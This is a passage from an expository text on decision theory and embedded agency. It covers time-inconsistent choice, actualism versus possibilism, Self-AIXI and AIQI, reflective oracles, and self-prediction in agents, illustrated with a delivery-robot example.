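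The economist Robert Strotz analysed such conflicts in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a person who plans spending over time and gives less weight to later satisfactions. If the weight falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, the person will still approve of the plan later. With other patterns, the person may come to prefer a different plan. Someone who discounts steeply between now and next year, but hardly at all between later years, will plan to start saving next year and then put it off again. Strotz described two strategies for a person who expects this. Precommitment removes the later option, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Consistent planning means choosing the best of the plans one will actually follow.

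Peter Hammond gave an example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A person can try an addictive drug or leave it alone. She would most like to try it and then stop, and least like to become an addict. But once she has tried it, her tastes will change and she will want to continue. A naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change, concludes that she wouldn't stop, and leaves the drug alone.

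Edward McClennen defended a further possibility in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even at a point where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Applied to the robot with the alarm, and counting points as it did at the start, the three approaches give these results:

| Kind of chooser | Prediction for the junction | First action | Average result |
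|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will drive on, because that looks best now | Leaves at once | 1.5 |
| Sophisticated | It will detour half the time | Recharges first | 2 |
| Resolute | It will drive on, because that is the plan, and it does | Leaves at once | 4 |

McClennen's best argument is that sophistication is wasteful. The sophisticated robot spends 2 minutes protecting itself from its own later choice, and a resolute robot saves that time. In some cases an agent would do better at every stage, even judged by its later preferences, if it could rely on itself to keep to a plan. McClennen thought that a theory of rationality should not forbid an agent from cooperating with itself like this.

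The usual reply rests on a principle championed by Hammond, that a rational choice depends only on the outcomes still open. When the robot reaches the junction, its earlier plan doesn't change those outcomes, and the charger is better by its present priorities. If it drives on, it seems that either it is acting against those priorities or they have changed back, leaving no conflict for resolution to settle. McClennen answered that adopting a plan can itself shape what the agent prefers when it is time to carry it out. Whether it can is partly a question of psychology or, for a robot, of engineering.

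A robot that assumes it will be resolute, but whose controller still responds to the alarm, is naive and earns 1.5. Resolution is also risky because the alarm may convey new information. If it sounds because the battery won't last as far as the dock, a robot that sticks to its plan will be stranded. A resolute agent therefore has to distinguish new information, which should make it reconsider its plan, from a change in priorities, which should not.

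### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about what a person ought to do when they could do the best thing later but won't. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, even though nothing prevents him from doing so. That would be worse than if he declined and the editor found someone else.

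According to actualism, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he ought to decline, because the value of accepting depends on what would actually happen if he accepted. According to possibilism, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The planner that predicts it will follow its habit reasons like an actualist, and the planner that assumes it will later make the best choice reasons like a possibilist.

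The best argument for actualism is that ignoring it leads to worse outcomes. If Procrastinate takes the possibilist's advice and accepts, the book goes without a review. A friend who knows him well would tell him to decline. Possibilists can reply that declining is the lesser evil given that he won't write the review, but that this doesn't settle what he ought to do. On their view, writing the review is up to him, so he has no right to treat his future laziness as a fixed fact.

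The best argument for possibilism is that actualism seems to excuse people too easily. Procrastinate has no duty to accept because he is unreliable, while a more conscientious colleague would have to take on the work. In more troubling versions of the case, actualism implies that a person ought to do something bad merely because they would otherwise choose to do something worse. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that Procrastinate still ought to accept and write, taken as one option, and that he can be criticized for not doing so. But this leaves them with the odd conclusion that he ought to accept and write, yet ought not to accept.

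Some philosophers take a middle position, which Douglas Portmore calls securitism. On this view, what an agent ought to do depends on what they can secure by what they decide now. If Procrastinate could form an intention today firm enough to get the review written, he ought to accept, and otherwise he ought to decline. Similarly, the robot should count "leave at once and drive on", worth 4, among its options only if it can lock its route before it leaves.

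The actualist is right about the narrower job of forecasting returns, because a rollout that leaves out the detour predicts the wrong return. The possibilist's objection applies better to the robot's habit of detouring to chargers. An engineer who sees the robot recharge before every trip should find out why it can't be relied on to drive past a charger, and fix that.

### Self-AIXI

In the examples so far, the agent already knows how likely it is to give in to its habit. A learning agent has to find this out from its own behaviour. The best-studied theoretical model of such an agent is Self-AIXI. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues derived it from Marcus Hutter's AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023).

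AIXI is an idealised agent that considers a large class of possible environments, typically all computable ones. It gives each a prior probability, usually higher for simpler environments, and updates these probabilities as it observes. It then searches through all future actions and observations and takes the best action, assuming it will also choose optimally at every later step. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour.

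AIXI assumes that it will later act as it plans to, which can lead it to repeat the same mistake. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A robot that reasons like AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It plans its actions but does not predict them, so it never learns that it misbehaves there.

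Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, written $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which serves as its self-model:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and $\mathcal P$ is the set of policies that it thinks it might be following. The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is its current probability that it is following $\pi$. After each of its own actions, the agent raises the weights of the policies that made the action likely and lowers the others, by Bayes' rule. It then chooses

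$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

The agent simulates taking each possible action in its environment model $\xi$, with $\zeta$ predicting its later actions, and takes the action with the highest expected return. It optimises only the present action and predicts the rest. The policy improvement argument applies because $\zeta$ gives action probabilities for every possible history. Self-AIXI therefore does at least as well under $\xi$ as the policy it predicts for itself. As the agent acts, $\zeta$ learns from the improved actions, so the next improvement starts from a better policy. The robot at the junction went through two rounds of this process.

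Catt and colleagues got the idea from practical systems such as MuZero, which train a policy network to predict the actions that their tree search selects, and then use the network to guide further searches. Self-AIXI goes further and leaves out the search over later actions altogether. In a small experiment, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

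In their main theorem, Catt and colleagues show that the expected difference between the best achievable value and the value Self-AIXI achieves shrinks to zero as the agent interacts with its true environment. Both values are measured with the mixture $\xi$.

1. The agent learns to predict itself. If its own policy $\pi_S$ is in the set $\mathcal P$, then $\zeta$ comes to agree with $\pi_S$ on the histories that the agent produces.
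2. Once $\zeta$ and $\pi_S$ agree, choosing the best present action hardly improves on the predicted policy. The room for one-step improvement therefore shrinks towards zero.
3. A policy with almost no room for one-step improvement is close to optimal. If the expected room is below $\beta$, the expected shortfall is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards lose weight per step and $\alpha$ comes from an extra condition on the agent's behaviour. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the shortfall is at most about 18 times $\beta$.

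The proof assumes that the true environment is in the class the agent considers, a standard assumption for AIXI too. The first step also needs a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the agent's prior must give some probability to the policy it is following. This is hard because that policy depends on the prior. Catt and colleagues assume it without constructing an interesting set of policies for which it holds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later constructed one using a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

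The extra condition in the third step has been harder to justify. It requires, roughly, that the agent's expected shortfall be not much larger after the worst possible next action than after the action it would normally take. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in exotic cases. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues keep the condition but note that no one has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth writes in his essay that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

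### Situations the agent never enters

Wyeth's essay illustrates the problem with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to get from one island to another, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. It swims very well, so the best plan is to jump in and swim. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink. If the agent assigns a high enough probability to choosing to sink, it will stay on the shore. It then never observes what it would do in the water, so its prediction never improves. The agent can predict perfectly that it will stay on the shore and still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

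The delivery robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose its record covers ten trips without recharging, five of them with a detour. Engineers then install a planner that would always make it drive on at the junction. The robot still predicts a 50% chance of a detour from its record, so it recharges before every trip. It never reaches the junction without recharging first, and its record stays at five out of ten. Three trips without recharging or taking a detour would lower the estimate to 5/13, or 38%, which is below the tipping point of 40%.

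Wyeth looked for a more transparent condition, under which the agent believes with high probability that it will keep choosing as it does now. He published a theorem that this kind of self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but later marked it as broken. The agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) solve the problem by making the agent experiment. Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. Each of the $|\mathcal A|$ available actions therefore has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$ in every situation. A large error about what follows an unusual action will be discovered, because the agent sometimes takes that action. The same holds for short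 sequences of unusual actions, and discounting makes very long sequences unimportant.

With this change, Kim and Lee can drop the off-policy condition. They show that the agent's value eventually stays within a margin of the best achievable value, where the margin depends on $\tau$. They still assume that the true environment and the agent's own policy are in the classes the agent considers.

Experimenting is slow and can be dangerous. If the robot acts at random on one decision in twenty and has two options at the start, it will leave without recharging about once in 40 trips, so it will need about 120 trips to collect the three observations that change its choice. It also has to keep making random choices after that. For an agent in the water, a random choice could be fatal. The theorem does not rule this out, because it only compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation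 onwards. Once the agent has drowned, no policy could do better, so the theorem still holds.

AIXI would not hesitate on the shore, because it assumes it will swim. But this trust in its later actions also leads it back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, because an agent that can learn that its later actions go wrong can also doubt them when they would have gone right.

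### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Self-AIXI predicts its later actions and uses those predictions to work out its later rewards. An agent can instead predict the rewards directly, and Bill Hibbard proposed such a design for agents with limited computing resources that may grow over time. Such an agent can't plan by working out its own later decisions, because it may make them with a more powerful computer than it has now.

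In the framework that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls self-modelling, the agent learns a model of its own values from experience. For each past step, it calculates the discounted sum of the utility it has obtained since then. It adds these sums to its history as though they were further observations, and learns a probabilistic model of the extended history $h'$. It then chooses

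$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\sum_v v\;\hat p(v\mid h',a),$$

where $v$ ranges over the possible values of the discounted sum. The agent's later choices appear nowhere in this formula, but they affect the sums from which the model learns. If the agent has obtained more utility after gaining computing power in the past, the model can reflect this without simulating a single decision of the larger agent.

Hibbard proposes this framework and argues that agents of this kind can evaluate increases in their resources, avoid being predictable to other agents, and keep their utility function consistent with its definition. He also considers ethical properties of AI systems hard to prove, and suggests estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead.

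Besides repairing Self-AIXI, Kim and Lee introduce a closely related agent called AIQI, which records the returns that followed its past actions, learns to predict the return of each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. It has no model of the environment and runs no rollouts. For any margin $\varepsilon$, they prove that the agent can be set up so that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, with probability 1. For a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions allow at most one random choice in a thousand. The agent also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of predictors must include the true distribution of returns under its own policy.

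The guarantee covers only an agent that learns from its own behaviour. If AIQI learns from histories that a different policy produced, it settles on the actions that are best when that other policy makes the later choices. If AIQI were trained on records of the delivery robot's old habit, it would learn to recharge before every trip, even if the robot it was going to control never took the detour.

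## How much of itself an agent can hold in its model

The guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own behaviour, but three obstacles limit how much of itself an agent can represent. Its memory may be too small for a description of itself (storage). Its processor may be too slow to run that description in time to use the result (time). And once the agent knows the result, it may act differently than predicted (consistency). These obstacles are separate, though people often combine them into the claim that a system can't contain itself. A larger memory wouldn't make the processor fast enough, and even an infinitely fast agent could still act differently after learning the prediction.

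An embedded agent is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, and her own decision is also a fact about that world.

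### Storage, time and consistency

Suppose the delivery robot has 8 gigabytes of memory. An uncompressed copy of that memory would take up all 8 gigabytes, leaving no room for a map or for the program that uses the copy.

Compression helps only if the memory's contents have a pattern. A memory of $N$ bits has $2^N$ possible states, but there are fewer than $2^{N-9}$ descriptions of at most $N-10$ bits. No compression scheme can therefore shorten more than one in 512 of these states by ten bits or more. But working robots are in unusually orderly states, with stretches of blank memory, repeated code and maps full of straight walls. A complete description of such a robot may well fit in its own memory.

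The time obstacle is harder to avoid. Suppose the robot has one second to decide, and its decision procedure takes $T$ steps of its processor. Simulating one of those steps costs $c$ steps, where $c$ is at least 1, and using the result takes another $u$ steps. A procedure that simulated itself in full would need

$$T\ge cT+u,$$

which is impossible if $u$ is greater than zero.

The robot can still simulate a version of itself that needs less computation. If each simulated step takes a millisecond under a simple base policy, 30 rollouts of 30 steps take 0.9 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds to compare them. Similarly, the robot that had to cross an arena among five others simulated a version of itself that ran the driving code without the internal simulator.

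A robot can also simulate itself planning, but the simulated robot always has less time to plan than the real one. Suppose the robot has one second to compare two actions, and simulates one later decision for each. Each of those decisions gets less than half a second. If each simulated decision is made the same way, the decisions at the next level get less than a quarter of a second, and those at the tenth level get less than a millisecond.

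This argument rules out only full, step-by-step simulation. If the robot's code has a rule that always sends it to the dock when its charge is below 10%, the robot can predict that choice without running the rest of the code. No method can find such a shortcut for every program.

Consistency would be an obstacle even with unlimited memory and speed. Suppose the robot learns a prediction of its route and its controller always takes the other one. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that it goes through the door, and $f(p)$ the actual probability once it knows the prediction. The prediction is correct only if

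$$f(p)=p.$$

For the contrary robot, $f(1)=0$ and $f(0)=1$, so neither definite prediction can be correct. If the robot reacted gradually, with $f(p)=1-p$, the prediction $p=1/2$ would be correct. Every continuous $f$ allows at least one correct prediction, because its graph starts on or above the diagonal, where $f(p)=p$, and ends on or below it, so the two must meet.

Most agents are not contrary. A robot that takes the corridor because it is quicker will still take it after learning that it will. At the opposite extreme from a contrary agent, a robot that does whatever it expects to do has $f(p)=p$ for every $p$. Every prediction is then correct, so the robot can't use correctness to choose between them.

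### A program with its own description

It may seem that a complete self-description must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it need not. Take any computable procedure $f$ that receives the text of a program and an input $x$. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ that behaves as if someone had handed it its own text:

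$$\varphi_e(x)=f(e,x),$$

where $\varphi_e(x)$ is the result of running $e$ on $x$.

The construction uses the same text in two ways. The program consists of a stored text and a set of instructions, which write out the text first as data and then again as instructions. If the stored text is a copy of those instructions, the output is the whole program. Programmers call a program that prints itself a quine. Any further instructions, such as "now simulate the program you have just written", go into both parts. The self-description therefore adds one extra copy of the code, so a robot with 50 megabytes of code needs another 50. A machine can thus hold a complete description of itself without paradox, as Minsky claimed.

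The program obtains its code but not the current contents of its memory. It could reconstruct those contents by starting from a known initial state and rerunning the code on a log of its inputs. This saves storage but takes time, because a robot that has been computing for an hour would need at least another hour on the same processor.

The theorem also doesn't help a program to predict itself in time. A program could be written to obtain its own text, simulate it on the present input, and output the opposite of the result. If it ever produced 1, the simulated run must have produced 0, yet both are runs of the same program on the same input. So it never produces anything, because each simulation starts another and the program runs forever.

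### Planning in a fully known world

In the case that most favours self-simulation, a planner knows the exact laws and current state of a world that moves in discrete steps. The world and the planner are both so compressible that a model of everything, including the planner, fits inside the planner. The planner can also finish any finite computation instantly. It searches through possible sequences of actions, shortest first, for one that leads to a target state. A good planner of this kind would avoid plans in which it drops an anvil on its own head and would find useful changes to its own program.

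An agent can search with a single stored model of the world, recording only what changes along each branch. If those changes are small, a substantial search may need only about twice the memory that the model takes up.

The planner can reason about its world only because it runs faster than the world, but it is part of that world and can't run faster than itself. This doesn't matter if it plans once and then follows the plan without planning again, because the virtual agent is then just a body with a list of actions. But if the plan includes planning again later, perhaps with a modified program, the search has to include that later search, which may include another. Instant computation covers only finite tasks, and these nested searches may not be finite.

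A deadline would make this chain of searches finite, because each later search would have fewer steps left to cover. But the model would then have to include a machine that can finish any computation within one time step, and such a machine would have to be possible under the world's laws.

A planner could leave most of its self-model unexpanded. The model would contain a rule such as "this part of the world holds a copy of this model", and the planner would work out details only when a question required them. The model's usefulness then depends on which questions the planner can answer with it, and how quickly. The planner could also treat itself as a black box and model only which outputs follow which inputs. This takes less computation, but such a model cannot incorporate evidence about the agent's inner workings, such as a report of a memory fault or, for a person, a brain scan.

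### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI, the ideal agent that Self-AIXI modifies, has no storage or time limits at all, and it still can't represent itself. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards, and $q$ is a program for a possible environment. The universal computer $U$ runs $q$ with the agent's actions as input. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given series of observations and rewards. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The alternating maxima and sums are AIXI's search through later actions, observations and rewards.

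AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. AIXI itself can't be approximated this way, roughly because it has to determine which action has the higher expected return, and improving estimates may never settle that when two returns are close. AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as consisting of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

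Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that each keep a list of policies the other might follow. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list and is then added, agent 2's beliefs change, so its own best policy may change to one that is missing from agent 1's list. Adding that policy may in turn change agent 1's best policy. To avoid this cycle and give both agents a grain of truth, the lists must already contain the policies that are best given those same lists.

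### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists study uncomputable problems using oracles, imaginary devices that a program can consult. A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, but it can't do this for every program that consults the oracle. Doing so takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limit with programs that consult it, and so on up a hierarchy. An agent at any level can determine whether each program at the levels below it will stop, but can't do this for every program at its own level.

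In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this problem with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question gives the oracle a program $M$, an input $h$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the probability that $M$ outputs 1 when run on $h$. The oracle answers yes if $q$ is greater than $p$ and no if $q$ is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

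That last permission prevents contradictions. Consider a program that uses Kleene's theorem to obtain its own text, asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the one case in which random answers are allowed. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

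A robot like the contrary one, which reacts to whether $p$ is above or below 1/2, has a jump in $f$ at 1/2, so its curve can skip over the diagonal. Random answers at that threshold fill the gap, so a correct prediction exists again.

The oracle must also handle programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if $q$ were any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle always answers, so an agent can get predictions from it by repeated halving. The agent asks how $q$ compares with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten questions it has found $q$ to within about a thousandth.

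A version of AIXI that considers all environments built from such programs can run on a machine with the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds with other agents like it. No computer can supply a reflective oracle outright, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, with no way to tell when a guess is good enough. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, count this strongly in favour of the approach. Limit-computability gives reflective AIXI an approximation that one could in principle stop at any time, a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

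### Universes that contain the agent

Reflective AIXI can reason about agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. They study groups of learning agents, where each agent has to predict others that are predicting it, so it needs a model of the world that includes itself.

Their agents have beliefs about universes. A universe $\lambda$ is a single probability distribution over the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. It describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. The agent averages over many universes, weighting each by its current probability $w$:

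$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h),\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

The left-hand formula is the self-model, which predicts the next action $a$ from the history $h$. The right-hand one is the environment model, which predicts the next percept $e$. Both use the same beliefs, which the agent updates after its own actions as well as after percepts. Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it learns nothing about the environment from its own actions.

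Meulemans and colleagues consider several ways to choose an action from such a model. The agent can search for the best policy over an unlimited horizon, ignoring its self-model. Or it can search a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict everything after that. The self-model gradually learns to predict the results of these short searches. A $k$-step search that ends in a prediction of $k$-step planning then effectively looks about $2k$ steps ahead, and repeating this extends the horizon further. The agent also predicts how it and the other learners around it will improve.

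The central result on prediction assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight $w$ to the true universe, which includes the agent. The mixture then gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability, so with probability 1, the agent's predictions about the whole future, including its own actions, converge to the true ones. The argument doesn't require the world to stay the same over time, so it also covers worlds with many other agents that are still learning.

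The total expected error, measured in bits of information, never exceeds

$$-\log_2 w.$$

If the true universe has prior weight 1/1024, the bound is 10 bits for the agent's entire life. The agent could reach that bound by assigning probability 1/2 to ten events that were certain.

As with Self-AIXI, the grain of truth is hard to secure because the agent's behaviour, and so the true universe, depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions. The first uses a reflective oracle, and they prove that any universe combining such agents with an environment that the oracle machines can run is in the agents' own hypothesis class. The second uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of a mixture over programs that can consult the inductor. They prove that this inductor exists, as Fallenstein and colleagues had done for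 reflective oracles, but both devices have drawbacks.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this program output 1 with a probability above $p$? | Does the mixture give this next bit a probability above $p$? |
| Programs that may never stop | Assigns the missing probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1 | Leaves the missing probability out |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
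| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A limited number of steps |

### One's own choice as evidence

An agent with a single set of beliefs that covers both itself and its surroundings can learn about other agents from its own choices. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

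In classical game theory, a player should defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. But two copies that run the same deterministic program on the same input will make the same choice, so they will either get 2 points each or 1 point each. An embedded agent that knows this expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues also work out a case in which the two players are copies but don't know it. They play many rounds, and each cares only about the current one. Let $s$ be an agent's current probability that its opponent is a copy, and $c$ the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. The expected scores are

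$$\text{cooperate: } 2\big[s+(1-s)c\big],\qquad \text{defect: } s+(1-s)(1+2c).$$

The difference is $2s-1$, so the agent cooperates when $s$ is above 1/2, whatever the value of $c$.

Suppose each agent begins with $s=0.2$. Both defect in the first round and see the other do the same. Identical moves are certain if the players are copies and less likely if they are not, so $s$ rises. If $m_k$ is the prior probability that an unrelated player would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds, then after those rounds

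$$s=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\,m_k}.$$

With $m_1=0.5$, $m_2=0.3$ and $m_3=0.2$, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If the opponent were not a copy and defected in the fourth round, the agent would get nothing instead of 1 point. It would then drop the hypothesis and defect in every later round.

If $m_k$ never falls below 0.1, an agent whose starting value $s$ is below about 0.09 defects for ever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting value because a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to a universe with two identical agents. Its description is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. The same reasoning applies to weaker similarities, such as those between AI systems built from the same base model or between animals that share genes.

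They measure similarity by how much more probable a policy and an environment are together than they would be if they were independent:

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

If a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ each have a prior of 1/100, but their combination has a prior probability of 1/200 instead of 1/10,000, then $S$ is about 5.6 bits. The bound on the agent's total prediction error falls by the same amount, from 13.3 to 7.6 bits. The actual error may fall by less, because the bound can be loose. Meulemans and colleagues note that some strongly linked priors produce exactly the same predictions as separate ones.

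Cooperation with a copy requires evidential decision theory as well as a model that contains the agent. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. An agent that used the same universes but followed causal decision theory would not revise its beliefs about its opponent when considering its own action, and it would defect.

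Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for the evidential rule. It allows new forms of cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is one of convenience, but the first has more force because two evidential copies earn twice as much as two causal ones. A causal theorist can reply that neither copy's act affects the other's, so each would have earned one point more by defecting. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether "yourself" means a single body or every copy that runs the program.

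### Joint prediction without an oracle

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its own model, which bears on whether the oracle is necessary. Their agent, joint AIXI, also predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, but it uses the usual hypotheses, without a reflective oracle. As with AIXI, these hypotheses do not include the agent's own behaviour.

They show that this can go wrong even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, and the total probability it gives to the percepts it receives falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule from any sequence of actions, because one of its hypotheses is exactly this environment and it doesn't try to explain the actions.

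The difference is that in joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. A hypothesis that contains the copying rule but predicts the actions badly can therefore end up with less weight than one that has the rule wrong but predicts the actions well. This may keep happening if no hypothesis captures how the actions arise.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the usual guarantee is missing, but not that the agent fails when it chooses its own actions. They assume that an adversary picks the actions, and the harmful sequences are uncomputable. Joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so it might produce such a sequence, but no one knows whether it would.

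Rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to 1 also fixes part of the problem. They can add up to less than 1 because some of its programs stop without producing another symbol. If it gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, dividing both by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem, though they think it unlikely.

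The two papers complement each other. An agent that predicts its own actions can lose track of even an obvious regularity in its surroundings if it lacks a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its hypotheses don't include the process that produces its actions. With a reflective oracle, they do include that process, so there is no reason to treat the actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this neatly resolves the problem.

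### Good predictions and good choices

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good actions, even with an oracle. The convergence theorem covers only the histories that actually occur, so an agent that wrongly expects to sink may still stay on the shore. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn about rewards as well as about each other, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can look optimal to the agents following them because of beliefs that their experience never contradicts. They conclude that such agents need to explore.

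They also raise further doubts about the "sensible off-policy" condition in the proof for Self-AIXI. Their own result for agents with a fixed planning depth depends on this condition, but they report that it fails for mixtures that weight universes by simplicity, as AIXI does. An agent that plans further ahead as it gets older doesn't need the condition, but each extra step of planning takes more computation.

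### Agents with limited computation

Reflective oracles remove the consistency obstacle, but only for agents with unlimited storage and time. A real robot can't store the exactly true hypothesis, because that hypothesis describes the whole world, including the robot. The robot therefore has no grain of truth in the strict sense, and the theorems don't apply. Bayesian reasoning normally works by ruling out hypotheses that conflict with the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant ask what an agent should do instead if it can't store even one valid hypothesis, and say it will have to update its beliefs in a non-Bayesian way.

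The error bound is also too loose to be useful for a universe of realistic complexity. If the shortest description of the true universe takes a billion bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and the bound is a billion bits. A robot that makes a few thousand decisions could be wrong about all of them without exceeding it. The robot needs a guarantee for simplified models that are good enough for its own decisions, and these results don't provide one.

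Limit-computability doesn't solve the problem either, because it only guarantees that an agent's guesses eventually converge on the right answer. A robot with one second to decide has to act on its current guess, without knowing how far off it is. Wrong guesses about itself can also affect what the robot does, and so change the right answer.

Wyeth and Hutter consider the assumption of unlimited computation the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They give the example of self-improvement, where an agent that can already compute everything it needs gains nothing from a faster program, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent's decision to rewrite its own code. Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model in 2012, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem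 of embedded agency, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

Other researchers start from the agent's limits. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent hasn't had time to prove, which could include statements about what its own program will output. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so an agent's hypothesis can be true without being complete. Neither requires the complete model of self and world that the planner in the fully known world was supposed to have.

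## Evaluating actions the agent expects not to take

An agent that compares two actions has to work out what would follow from each, although it will take only one. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action that it may not take. The planning loop can evaluate action counterfactuals easily because it treats the first action as a free input, whether or not the real agent would take that action. An embedded agent that knows its own program has no free input. It has to derive its choice from its model like any other fact, and it may derive that it will not take one of its options.

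Suppose the delivery robot can tell from its code that it will take the corridor. If it asks what return $r$ to expect given that it goes through the door, the usual rule for conditional probability gives

$$P(r\mid \text{door})=\frac{P(r\ \text{and door})}{P(\text{door})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

The robot can't compare the corridor with an undefined number. Agents that reason by logical proof have a worse problem, because they do get an answer, but it can be absurd.

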